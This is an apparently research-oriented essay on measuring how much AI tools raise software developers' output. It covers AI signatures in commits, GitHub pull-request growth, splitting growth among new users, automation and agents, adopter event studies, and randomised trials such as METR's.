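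The final version, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, covers more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers and estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US. The earlier version's data end in December 2024. Searches for signs of agents found very little from that period, so Robbes and colleagues dropped 2024 from their study. The two results are compatible because AI help in 2024 came mostly from autocomplete and chatbots rather than agents. A series built only on signs of agents would therefore make AI coding appear to begin in 2025.

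The detector covers only Python, and Daniotti and colleagues kept only functions in which a commit changed more than 80% of the lines. They would have left out Mara's four-line fix if it was part of a long function, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### When the signs change but the use doesn't

Suppose a group of developers makes 1,000 commits a month, 400 of them with the same agent. In May, 300 of those 400 carry the agent's signature. In June the vendor makes signatures opt-in, and only 30 carry one. The marked share of all commits falls from 30% to 3%, and unmarked commits rise from 700 to 970. An analyst might conclude that the developers had nearly stopped using AI and were making 39% more commits without it, although their work had not changed. The new default would also distort any comparison of growth in marked and unmarked commits.

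Individual developers can cause the same problem on purpose. Robbes and colleagues describe a setting in Claude Code that removes its marks from commits, and one in Codex that changes how it names branches. They also saw developers write long instructions telling Claude Code not to sign its work, and set up an automatic job that strips Codex's labels from pull requests. If hiding AI use becomes more common, the amount of marked work could level off while actual use keeps growing.

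Conventions also change. AGENTS.md began as Codex's instruction file, but by June 2026 its website listed 24 agents that used the format. Still treating the file as a sign of Codex would attribute other agents' growth to Codex.

The Replit search may be another example. The words "Generated by Replit" matched 385,668 commits in the December 2024 edition of World of Code but only four in the October 2025 edition. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the drop to their incomplete search pattern. Replit may also have changed its commit messages, since the same words had worked before. Either way, someone using that pattern for both editions would have reported that Replit had almost disappeared.

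Changing the unit can also distort a series. Khosravani and Mockus write that Copilot's configuration files more than doubled, but they compare a count of projects (92,276) with a count of file versions (211,166). One project can have many file versions. Claude's configuration files had 888,177 versions in only 21,078 projects.

Dated snapshots guard against some of these errors if they include commit messages, author names and file lists, because an analyst can then rerun the whole series under a new search rule. It also helps to plot each sign of AI use separately and keep a dated list of changes to the tools' defaults. If signatures halve within a week across unrelated projects, but those projects keep committing at the usual rate and updating their agent files, a new default is a better explanation than thousands of people giving up the tool at once. A code-based detector is another check,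 because removing a signature doesn't change the code.

Saved conversations with AI could help measure how much AI-assisted work carries no other sign of AI. For *From Conversation to Contribution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 13,360 chat sessions that developers had stored in 1,356 public repositories. Commits followed nearly all of the sessions, so researchers could check how many of those commits carry any other sign of AI. Developers who publish their chats are probably more open about using AI than most, so the share of unmarked commits among them would tend to understate the share among other developers.

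## Separating AI speedup from more people, money and automation

Most of the recent growth in public commits carries no visible sign of AI. Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026), which draws on counts by Paul Kinlan, gives 27.7 million public commits for the week of 29 September 2025 and 57.8 million for the week of 16 March 2026. Weekly commits marked as Claude Code's rose from 180,000 to 2.6 million over the same period, while commits without that mark doubled. Hidden AI use could explain that doubling, but so could new users, cheap tools, investors' money or ordinary automation. An analyst has to break the total down to distinguish between these causes.

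### Two ways to split a total

Activity can rise because more people are working or because each of them does more:

total activity = active accounts × activity per account.

*GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub's yearly commits rose 2.66-fold, from 12.9 billion to 34.3 billion. GitHub had about 180 million developers in late 2025, including 36 million who had joined in the past year, so its user base had grown by about 25%. If it grew by another 25% in 2026, commits per account rose 2.66 / 1.25 ≈ 2.1-fold. Because the two factors multiply, logarithms give each one's share of the growth. Under this assumption, extra accounts contributed log 1.25 / log 2.66, or about 23%, and extra commits per account contributed the other 77%.

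This is rough because many people open an account and never commit anything. GH Archive would give a better count of active accounts, since it records which ones pushed in a given month.

The other split is by who appears to have done the work:

total activity = AI-marked work + other bots' work + unmarked work.

The other bots, such as Dependabot, follow fixed rules. Unmarked work is everything left over, whether a person or an unsigned agent did it. These parts add up to the total, so each part's share of the growth is its own increase divided by the total increase.

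### Public commits, September 2025 to March 2026

Between the two weeks Kinlan compared, Claude-marked commits rose by 2.42 million and all public commits by 30.1 million, so Claude-marked commits account for about 8% of the growth. Conffab attributes roughly 5% of public commits, or 2.9 million a week in March, to all AI coding tools together. Even if these tools had started from zero, they would account for less than 10% of the growth.

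If commits had simply kept growing at 25% a year, the rate GitHub reported for pushes in 2025, the weekly total would have risen by about 3 million by March, which accounts for another 10% of the rise. Some of the remaining rise may not be real, because if Kinlan counted both weeks' commits in March, the September figure leaves out anything people had deleted in between.

### Pull requests, March to September 2026

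Agents account for much more of the growth in pull requests. According to EconoTimes, agents started 110 million pull requests in September 2026, more than 40% of the total. That was about six times as many as in March, when their share was 17%. The total was therefore about 108 million in March, of which agents started about 18 million, and under 275 million in September. Pull requests without an agent label rose from about 90 million to under 165 million, an increase of up to about 85%.

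The number of pull requests merged gives a lower limit on the number opened. GitHub's chart showed about 220 million merged a month by September. Some of those were opened in August, but with numbers rising this fast, people and agents must have opened at least about as many in September as they merged.

| Pull requests (millions) | March | September, if agents began 40% | September, if 220 million in all |
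|---|---|---|---|
| Begun by agents | 18 | 110 | 110 |
| Without the label | 90 | 165 | 110 |
| All | 108 | 275 | 220 |
| Rise without the label | | about 85% | about 23% |

The true figure is probably nearer the higher one. In April, Vladimir Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer, reported a monthly peak of 90 million merged pull requests, about 83% of the 108 million opened in March. If the same ratio held in September, 220 million merged would mean about 264 million opened, and unlabelled pull requests would have risen by about 72%. The upper limit also depends on rounding, and falls from 85% to 69% if agents' pull requests rose 5.5-fold instead of sixfold.

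Labelled agents thus account for 55% to 82% of the growth in pull requests, while Claude Code accounted for 8% of the earlier growth in commits. The pull request data is more recent, which explains part of the difference, since agents spread quickly during 2026. GitHub can also see private projects and may recognise its own agents from internal records, while Kinlan had only the marks on public commits.

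Estimates of the share of pull requests made with coding agents depend heavily on which pull requests are counted. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) found public marks of agents on 21% of the 600 most recent public pull requests in a sample from about August. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found a share of 17.8% in a sample of 1,990 from late November, but 30.1% for the whole of October across 32 programming languages. Sampling error on 1,990 pull requests is under two percentage points, too small to explain the gap between 17.8% and 30.1%. The samples of recent pull requests may reflect the hour at which Amplifying drew them, and the October count may omit repositories that contain little code.

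The share is lower in projects that other software relies on. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) reports that agents co-authored 10% of pull requests in a million critical repositories in May.

| Source | Pull requests covered | Agent share |
|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes | GitHub, public and private | 17% in March 2026, over 40% in September |
| Amplifying | Latest 600 public | 21% in about August 2026 |
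| Amplifying | Public, 32 languages | 30.1% in October 2026 |
| Amplifying | Latest 1,990 public | 17.8% in late November 2026 |
| AI World | One million critical repositories | 2% in October 2025, 10% in May 2026 |

The measured share of commits with declared AI use also depends on the method. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) looked for four kinds of declaration in 5,682 repositories and found them on 4.13% of commits in the first half of 2026. An analysis by the research firm RedMonk looked for two kinds in fifteen large projects and found them on less than 1% of commits.

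### What the unmarked work could be

Hidden AI use is the obvious candidate to explain the growth in unmarked public commits, but to explain all of that growth up to March, there would have to be about ten unmarked AI commits for every marked one. A search can miss that many if it looks only for an agent's own account. Kinlan's search probably didn't make that error, because a count of 2.6 million a week almost certainly includes message signatures too.

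Commits that don't credit AI can also rise when developers start using it. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) followed 5,346 developers and excluded every commit that credited Claude as co-author. The remaining commits still rose by about 18 per developer when people adopted Claude Code. These developers may have used AI without crediting it, or they may have adopted the tool during a busy period.

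Even widespread hidden use needn't add many commits. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI's 29% share of US Python functions raised quarterly contributions by only 3.6%, which is far too little to double total commits. Agents do far more per request than the tools in those data, so their effect is probably larger, but it would have to be very large to double the total. If adopters started with a quarter of all commits and nobody else changed, adopters would have to make five times as many commits as before. Studies of adopters, such as the one by Demirer and colleagues, can show whether a rise of that size is realistic.

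Marked work can also become unmarked. Amplifying's December edition counts 170 pull requests from the Copilot agent in the latest week and nine from Google's agent Jules, down 99% and nearly 100% in four weeks. Amplifying calls Copilot's decline real because it counts pull requests from that agent's own account exactly. Two rival products are unlikely to have lost nearly all their users in the same month, so a change in the accounts or labels seems more likely. Any work that continued without those accounts or labels would count as unmarked.

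Other bots could matter as much as agents. Dependency bots opened 19% of the pull requests in Amplifying's August sample and 7.4% in the later one. Many of these bots run on a schedule, so a sample taken just after a scheduled run will contain more of their pull requests. An analyst who doesn't remove these could mistake a surge in routine updates for human work.

If GitHub changed how it identifies agent pull requests, the estimate could be too high or too low. For example, if GitHub began recognising more agents between March and September, some pull requests that it left unlabelled in March would have been labelled in September. The measured agent share would then have grown faster than the true share, and the true rise in other pull requests would be larger than the one calculated above.

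### Rival causes and how to test them

If new people explain the growth, it should be concentrated in new accounts, while accounts from 2023 keep committing at about the same rate as before. If people joined at 2025's pace, about 18 million joined between the two weeks Kinlan compared. To produce the whole rise, they would have had to average about 1.7 public commits a week each, roughly eleven times the average for existing accounts. This is possible, since many old accounts are dormant and a newcomer with an agent can make many commits. Splitting the total by the year each account opened would test the explanation directly.

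Comparing countries is another test. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) reports that India alone added more than 5 million developers in 2025, so newcomers should raise activity more in India than in countries with few sign-ups. Syria's activity grew quickly from late 2025, but this coincided with GitHub widening access there after sanctions were relaxed.

AI also brings in some of the newcomers. GitHub reports that sign-ups jumped when it released a free version of Copilot in late 2024. If someone could not have programmed without AI, their commits are an effect of AI, but they don't show that existing programmers got faster.

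**Free and subsidised tools.** Activity should jump when a tool becomes free and fall when its price rises, even if the model stays the same. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, describes a study of 187,489 developers in which GitHub gave free Copilot access to those on one side of a threshold in an internal ranking. Developers just above and below the threshold should otherwise be similar. Free access raised coding's share of activity by 5.4 percentage points and lowered project management's by 10, but these shares don't measure how much more work developers got done.

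Price rises are harder to use. AI World reports that subsidies for AI use shrank around April 2026, and that pull requests without an agent as co-author fell for two months from March. Higher prices could have caused the fall, but code production dips every April, so the fall needs to be compared with the size of the dip in earlier years.

AI startups that raise money hire programmers, who would write more code even without AI tools. This growth should appear mainly in company-owned AI projects, with more contributors in each. Amplifying found that 36% of the agent pull requests it could classify were in AI and machine-learning repositories. An investment boom could explain this, but AI developers may use agents more than other developers do. An analyst can measure how much growth remains after removing AI repositories, then check whether activity per contributor rose in those repositories.

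**Automated build and release systems.** GitHub Actions runs tests, builds and other routine jobs. Its use grew from 500 million minutes a week in 2023 to 1 billion in 2025 and at least 2.1 billion in one week of April 2026, according to GitHub's chief operating officer, quoted by Willison. Automation was therefore growing before agents were common. Some of these jobs make commits, for example to raise a version number. These commits tend to have nearly identical messages and arrive at fixed times, so an analyst can find them by removing the numbers from commit messages and grouping those that match. The growth in minutes is poor evidence that automation is a separate cause, because agents' pushes also trigger tests.

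An agent running in a loop can commit all night, and Replit's agent saves a commit after every prompt. A few such projects can distort an average. GitHub found that new repositories with an agent configuration file averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. A single looping agent could produce a gap that large. If 99 repositories made 10 commits each and one with a looping agent made 7,010, the average would be 80, or eight times what the other repositories made. Using medians or counting the days on which each account made a commit avoids this problem.

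Weekend activity also helps identify automation, because automated loops keep running at weekends. In Amplifying's August data, marked pull requests fell at weekends by 10.6% for Claude Code and 22.4% for the Copilot agent, but by only 0.7% for Jules. Jules may run more automated jobs, or it may just have more hobbyists who code at weekends.

**Smaller commits.** If people and agents are only splitting the same work into smaller commits, commits should rise faster than merged pull requests, and each commit should change fewer lines. By Tom's Hardware's figures, commits grew sixfold and merged pull requests fourfold over the year to September 2026. Commits per merged pull request therefore rose 1.5-fold, which accounts for about 23% of the growth in commits on a logarithmic scale. Pull requests can shrink too, but Rojas reports that 87% of those started by agents change several files, compared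 with 79% of the others.

**Targets that reward activity.** When a company judges its programmers by merged pull requests, they have a reason to split the same work into more of them. Activity should then jump when the target begins and peak before performance reviews. It should also rise in the company's repositories but not in the same people's hobby projects, which can serve as a comparison. If the programmers are really getting more done, measures that don't count toward the target, such as finished releases, should rise too.

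### Causes that push counts down

Some causes can hide a speedup. GitHub now lets maintainers cap the number of open pull requests from outsiders, accept pull requests only from collaborators, or turn them off. Where maintainers do this, outsiders' pull requests should fall at once while the maintainers' own commits continue. These limits could explain part of the fall that AI World found from March 2026, because critical projects are among those with the most unwanted contributions. Splitting pull requests by whether the author had permission to change the project would test this.

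Developers may also move work to private repositories, perhaps to keep AI companies from training on it. The public repository then shows few new commits, while new versions keep appearing on PyPI or npm. Comparing a project's commits with its releases would reveal this for published packages, but not for a company's internal software. A flat count of public activity is therefore weak evidence that AI has had no effect.

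### Groups that AI should not have affected

Some causes other than AI affect everyone at about the same time. To remove their effects, researchers compare people who gained an AI tool with similar people who didn't. Suppose commits rise from 100 to 150 in a language that the tool supports, and from 100 to 120 in one that it doesn't. The estimated effect of the tool is 50 − 20 = 30 commits. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that commits in both languages would have risen by 20 without the tool, so researchers check whether they followed similar trends before the tool was introduced.

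Copilot's early limits on languages and editors provided several comparison groups. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024) compares packages in Python, which Copilot supported from the start, with packages in R, which it didn't, and repeats the test with Rust and Haskell. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) compares five languages that Copilot endorsed with seven others. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024) uses a comparison group of 3,146 projects whose developers worked in editors that Copilot didn't support. This comparison is weaker because developers choose their editors, possibly for reasons that also affect their output.

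Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 cut off access for people who hadn't chosen to stop using it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compares GitHub users in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain for one week before the ban and one week after. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares Italy with France and Portugal, confirms that activity had followed parallel trends before the ban, and also studies the period after it ended. The return of access makes the test stronger because a holiday or a change at GitHub might coincide with the start of the ban, but its effect is unlikely to reverse on the day the ban ends.

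Comparison groups with little agent use have almost disappeared. In October 2026, even Vue, the least affected of Amplifying's 32 languages, showed signs of agent use in 16.3% of its public pull requests, compared with 42.6% for Swift. Researchers can still test whether activity grew more where agents do more of the work. But Swift is the main language for iPhone apps, so newcomers drawn in by agents to build apps could make Swift grow faster even if no existing programmer sped up.

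### Checking the dates

If better AI drives the growth, activity should speed up after major AI releases and not before. Fedorov dates a sharp acceleration in work with agents to the second half of December 2025, and another occurred on GitHub around June 2026. Some changes fail this test. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) finds that the mix of programming languages on GitHub was already shifting before coding agents arrived, so agents can't have started it.

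Choosing a start date for Copilot is difficult because its limited preview began in June 2021, its general release followed in June 2022, and the comparison of Python and R uses October 2021. An analyst who can pick among these three dates is more likely to find one that fits the data.

Frequent model releases also make coincidences likely. If twelve releases are spread evenly over a year, 46% of days fall within two weeks after one, so nearly half of unrelated jumps would seem to follow a new model. Analysts can reduce this risk by naming the releases and the expected effects in advance, then rerunning the analysis on dates when nothing came out. Large jumps can also happen without AI. In GitHub's data since 2020, contributions from one economy to another's public projects rose fastest in the second quarter of 2020, by 21%, when the pandemic was keeping people at home. The second-fastest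 rise was 16%, in the first quarter of 2026.

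## Estimating how AI tools change a developer's activity

Site-wide totals mix people who use AI with people who don't. An adopter study instead follows individual developers before and after they start using a tool, and compares them with similar developers who hadn't started using it. New accounts can't inflate the result, because everyone in the study was already active.

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimate that weekly commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when supervised agents are added, and 180% when agents that work alone are added too. Nobody assigned these tools at random, so the estimates are reliable only if the adoption dates are accurate and the comparison developers are well chosen.

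### Dating adoption

For three agents, the adoption dates come from public traces. A developer's Claude Code date is their first commit to a CLAUDE.md file, and their Codex date is their first pull request from a branch whose name begins with "codex/". Copilot's autonomous agent opens pull requests from its own account, so the researchers inferred who had given it the task by looking first for a co-author named in the commits, then for a requested reviewer, then for anyone assigned to the pull request. This linked 694,407 pull requests (all but 0.2%) to 109,746 people.

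A Copilot subscription that began in 2022 must have been for autocomplete, the only AI tool Copilot offered then. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied the dates for Copilot's other tools. Outsiders can't repeat that part of the study, but they could collect the public dates.

Some of these adoption dates are probably late. If a developer uses Claude Code for a month before writing a CLAUDE.md file, the "before" period already includes AI-assisted work and the measured gain will be too small. The dates also leave out people who try Claude Code once and never write the file. The Claude Code estimate therefore applies to people who used the tool fairly seriously, and the average gain among everyone who tried it is probably lower.

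### Choosing a comparison developer

Suppose Mara first commits a CLAUDE.md file on 10 June 2025. Demirer and colleagues would not compare her with a developer who was active that month and showed no sign of using AI. That developer may have been using AI without leaving a trace, which would hide part of the effect. Developers who still hadn't adopted AI by then may also have been less active in general, which would exaggerate the effect.

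The comparison developer is someone who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024 and never adopted any of the tools in the study. Using the same weeks of the previous year cancels out the effects of holidays and university terms.

The control must have opened a pull request on that exact day because people tend to take up tools when they are busy. Without this rule, the study would often compare a developer in the middle of a project with one who was taking a break. For some tools, adoption dates come from subscription or internal usage records and needn't coincide with any public coding, so both developers must have made a commit and opened a pull request during the matching week.

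The matching program picks the qualifying person whose total commits over the previous 11 weeks are closest to Mara's, and doesn't use that person again. Both must also have made a commit at least 11 weeks earlier, which excludes accounts created just to try a tool.

All the controls had been active on GitHub since before 2020, but the study doesn't mention requiring this of people who adopted Codex or Copilot's autonomous agent. Some of those adopters may be newer programmers whose activity would have grown faster even without these tools.

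### The event-study equation

The study divides each developer's weekly commits by their own average over the 11 weeks before adoption. If Mara averaged four commits a week and makes ten in the 25th week after adopting Claude Code, her score for that week is 2.5. If her control averaged five and makes six in the matching week of the previous year, the control's score is 1.2. The difference is 1.3, meaning Mara's commits rose 130 percentage points more than her control's.

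An event study averages these differences across all the pairs, separately for each week before and after adoption:

Tᵢₜ − Cᵢₜ = Σ βₖ · 1{t − aᵢ = k} + αᵢ + εᵢₜ, with k running from −11 to 30.

Tᵢₜ is the score of developer i in week t, Cᵢₜ is the control's score, and aᵢ is the week of adoption. The term 1{t − aᵢ = k} equals one if week t is k weeks after adoption and zero otherwise, so it selects the βₖ for that week. The term αᵢ accounts for any constant gap between the two members of a pair, and εᵢₜ is the remaining variation. The researchers shift the results so that the β values before adoption average zero. A β₂₅ of 1.3 would mean that adopters were 130 percentage points ahead, on average, 25 weeks after adoption.

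The β values are nearly flat in the weeks before adoption for every tool type with a control group. They would have risen if adopters had already been pulling ahead of their controls. This is good evidence against a gradual difference between the groups, but it can't rule out something else that changed in the same week as adoption.

The study drops the weeks after a developer's last recorded commit instead of counting them as zeros, because it can't tell whether the person was idle or had left GitHub. The results therefore describe developers who kept committing. Someone who tried an agent, disliked it and gave up public coding would not lower the average.

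### What happened to commits

| Rise in weekly commits | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 | Weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 61% | 40% | 36% |
| Supervised agents, all | 115% | 90% | 109% |
| Claude Code | 186% | 140% | 199% |
| Copilot's supervised agent | 107% | 51% | 43% |
| Codex, supervised use | 107% | 74% | 94% |
| Autonomous agents' own commits | 85% | 44% | 34% |

Demirer and colleagues prefer the last column because people experiment with a new tool at first. They add up its rows to get their headline figures of 145% (36% for autocomplete plus 109% for supervised agents) and 179% (adding another 34% for autonomous agents).

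The study didn't follow the same developers through all three steps. The autocomplete figure comes from people who adopted it in 2022 and averaged 18 commits a week beforehand. The other two figures come mostly from people who adopted agents in 2025 and averaged fewer than six. If the second group already used autocomplete, the gains should multiply, giving 1.36 × (1 + 1.09 + 0.34) ≈ 3.3 times the original output, or a 230% rise. If they had never used it, their total rise would be 109% + 34% = 143%. The 180% is best read as a rough summary of progress across three generations of tools.

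The figure for autonomous agents has no control group. An agent has no commits before the developer adopts it, so the study counts all its later commits as a gain, even if the developer would otherwise have written the same code. If she would have, she now writes less herself, which lowers the figure for supervised agents. The sum of the two figures is therefore more reliable than either one.

The gain from supervised agents fell after the first ten weeks and then rose again. The rise could have happened because people got better at using the agents or because the models improved. People who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release help separate these explanations, because the same number of weeks after adoption meant nearly the same date for all of them. Their gain shrank and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, and it rose sharply after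 Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025. Early adopters of autocomplete, whose model didn't change during the period studied, showed no later rise.

This suggests that better models explain the rise more than practice does, though the rise covers only a few weeks around the end of the year. Demirer and colleagues also cite a study of the Cursor editor, whose users sent its agent 44% more messages per week after Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 appeared.

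### Bursts of activity

Even with a control who was active on the same day, taking up a new tool may be a sign that a busy period is starting. To see how large this effect could be, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products that aren't AI tools: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription with extra collaboration features, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run the same way on any computer. Docker is especially useful because the researchers date its adoption the same way as Claude Code's, from the first commit to a particular file.

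Commits jumped when people adopted Docker or GitHub Pro, then fell back within about five weeks. By weeks 21–30, the remaining rise was 23% for Docker and 14% for GitHub Pro. The researchers conclude that GitHub Pro had no lasting effect, but the estimate comes from only about 1,200 people and has a standard error of 10.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7% to 36%. The top of that interval is about as large as the whole gain measured for autocomplete, which was 36%. The GitHub Pro test alone therefore can't show that the autocomplete result is more than a burst of activity.

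The Docker estimate of 23% is much more precise, and it supports the result for agents. Even if Docker did nothing for productivity and the whole 23% was bias, subtracting it from the 109% estimate for agents would leave 86%. Some people who adopted Docker in 2025 were probably also starting to use AI agents. If so, the 23% includes some AI uplift, and subtracting all of it removes too much.

### Growth between the two years

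Taking controls from 2024 could also bias the estimate. If developers' activity grew faster during the study period in 2025 than it did in 2024, for reasons unrelated to the tool, the study would attribute the extra growth to the tool. A constant difference between the two years would not cause this bias, because the study compares each person with their own earlier average.

The middle of the "before" period and the middle of weeks 21–30 are about 31 weeks apart. If commits per developer had been flat in 2024 and then grown at 25% a year in 2025, the estimate would be about 14 percentage points too high. Growth unrelated to the tool could explain the whole 109% only if it more than tripled commits per developer in a year.

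The Docker comparison is also a check on this. The study compares people who adopted Docker in 2025 with controls from 2024, so the 23% already includes any general growth between those years. The GitHub Pro comparison can't be used for this check because it is between 2022 and 2021.

### Self-selection

A lasting change in someone's work that begins when they adopt the tool is harder to separate from the tool's effect. If someone starts using Claude Code when they leave a job to build a product, their public commits might have risen and stayed high for months without it, so a flat trend before adoption and a stable gain afterwards would not rule out this explanation. The Docker comparison removes this bias only if people who adopt Docker are as likely to be starting a large project as people who adopt Claude Code.

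The differences between tools suggest that selection could matter a lot. The gain was 199% for Claude Code and 43% for Copilot's supervised agent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether Claude Code was better or whether its users were more skilled programmers who would have gained more from any tool. If differences between users can explain much of that gap, they could also explain part of the estimated gains.

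A useful test would compare early adopters of a tool with developers who adopted it six months later, since these two groups are probably more alike than adopters and non-adopters. If the tool causes the rise in activity, a gap between the groups should open when the first group adopts it and narrow when the second does.

The researchers also used GitHub's internal records for November 2025 to check whether public work gives a fair picture. Public traces identified only 24.2% of the people using Copilot's autonomous agent, because the rest used it only in private repositories. The identified users did 72.9% of their agent work in public, which the researchers take as a sign that the public record is representative of these developers' work.

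But the 72.9% covers only their use of the agent. A company programmer might make 20 private commits a week without the agent and one public commit to a hobby project. If the agent doubles her public commits, the study records a 100% gain, although her total commits have risen by less than 5%.

### The average gain and the gain in total commits

The gains in the table are averages of individual percentage changes, so they give someone who makes one commit a month the same weight as someone who makes a hundred a week. This matters because the least active developers had by far the largest percentage gains. Demirer and colleagues split the people using supervised agents into four equal groups by their earlier activity:

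| Group | Commits a week before | Rise | Extra commits a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 0.4 | 217% | 0.9 |
| Second quarter | 1.5 | 113% | 1.7 |
| Third quarter | 4.2 | 79% | 3.3 |
| Most active quarter | 20.7 | 62% | 12.8 |

The four percentages average about 118%, but one developer from each group would together have gone from 26.8 commits a week before adoption to 45.5 after, a rise of only 70%. The average is higher because it counts each group equally, even though the most active quarter made 77% of the commits before adoption. The least active quarter tripled its output, but this added less than one commit a week per person.

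Even 70% is probably too high, because the same problem occurs inside the most active quarter, where people's activity varies widely. The study also compares total commits within each tenth of developers. The rise was 11.6% for the most active tenth, 25% for the next and 36% for the one after that. The most active quarter consists of the first two of these groups and half of the third, so its total should have risen by somewhere between 12% and 36%. Using that range instead of 62% gives an overall rise of about 31% to 50%. (The researchers limit the influence of extreme values, which may make the figure for the busiest group a little low.)

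These results make it unlikely that hidden AI use explains most of the doubling in unmarked public commits between September 2025 and March 2026. Even if every developer had started using a supervised agent during those months, a 70% rise in their commits would not have doubled the total. If the new adopters had been making a quarter of all commits, the total would have risen by about 18%. Autonomous agents and newer models would add something, but new accounts and other automation probably account for much of the rise.

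### When companies choose the tools

A company's decision to buy an AI tool is less closely tied to any one programmer's busy period. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, use this to study 718 companies whose engineering data passes through Jellyfish, a firm that sells tools for tracking software teams. They compare companies that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. They argue that security reviews, legal approval and small trials take longer at some companies than at others, for reasons mostly unrelated to how fast the company is growing.

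Commits rose 9% after companies adopted AI assistants and 20% after they adopted agents. These figures are much lower than those from GitHub, partly because they include employees who didn't use the tools. If half the staff used agents, which is only a guess, and everyone else's commits stayed the same, a 20% average would mean a 40% gain among users, within the 31% to 50% range calculated above. Both measured figures are higher than the 3.6% that Daniotti and colleagues found in data mostly from before agents.

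### Randomised trials

Randomised trials avoid the bias that arises when developers choose whether to use AI. For autocomplete, their results are fairly close to the GitHub study's. Demirer and colleagues cite three field experiments by Cui and co-authors, which tested the same tool in the same period and found that it raised productivity by about 26%. The GitHub estimate is 36% for the average developer, or 23% when the four activity groups are weighted by their commits. The similar results make it less likely that the autocomplete effect is just a burst of activity, which the GitHub Pro test couldn't rule out. Demirer and Musolff worked on both studies, so the check isn't fully independent.

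Trials of agents have produced very different results. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether to allow AI for each task. When it did, the developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

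METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the follow-up's results are unreliable evidence of AI's current effect.

| | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
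| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another finished none of the tasks that prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the rules.

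A trial can miss most of a speedup if developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI reduces the time by 5% on six of them and by 80% on the other four, which is 35% overall. If she keeps those four out of the trial, it will show a saving of only 5%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. A reanalysis of the tasks that did enter the trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives some support for this. It estimates a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%.

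A newer design compares AI models with each other, so nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly gave people one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program for training an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone was given the same task, nobody could hold back the tasks best suited to AI.

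The pilot covers only one task and measures the gain from one model to the next, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Still, a gain of that size suggests that the GitHub study, whose data end in March 2026, no longer reflects what current agents do.

### Why the results can differ

Comparing similar developers removes much of the conflict between these results. METR's original developers knew their projects well and were probably more like the busiest people in the GitHub study than the quarter who made one commit every two or three weeks. The busiest tenth made 11.6% more commits with supervised agents. In METR's follow-up, the 4% and 18% cuts in time imply 4% and 22% more tasks per hour. Commits and tasks are different measures, but these figures are much closer to each other than "19% slower" is to "109% more".

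The tools also changed. METR's original trial ended in June 2025, while the GitHub study follows people who adopted agents throughout 2025 and includes the rise after Opus 4.5.

The two kinds of study also measure different things, and time per task can rise while a developer gets more done. Suppose Mara needs an hour to finish a task by herself. With an agent, each task takes 75 minutes, but she can keep two going at once, so she finishes 1.6 tasks an hour. A trial that timed each task from start to finish would find her 25% slower, while her commits on GitHub would rise by 60%. Developers in METR's follow-up said they often worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to report. Such overlapping work probably explains less of the 2025 slowdown, since running several agents at once was less common then.

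Adopters may also spend more hours programming, perhaps because agents make it practical to work on a side project in the evening. The extra hours would raise their weekly commits even if no task got faster. An analyst could check whether adopters' commits spread into evenings and weekends, but would first have to exclude commits that agents made while running unattended.

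## Following the gain from written code to released software

Programmers who write code faster don't necessarily release more software, because somebody still has to review the code, merge it and publish a new version. Demirer and colleagues, who found large rises in adopters' commits, also measured their other activity, from lines of code to releases. They found that the gain shrinks sharply between writing code and releasing software, which they call attenuation.

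### The gain at each stage

The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, compared with similar developers from a year earlier. The last column covers Docker, a packaging tool the researchers used to see how much activity rises when people adopt a tool that isn't AI.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents' own work | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 183% |
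| Files touched | 51% | 187% | 52% | 68% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 23% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 22% |
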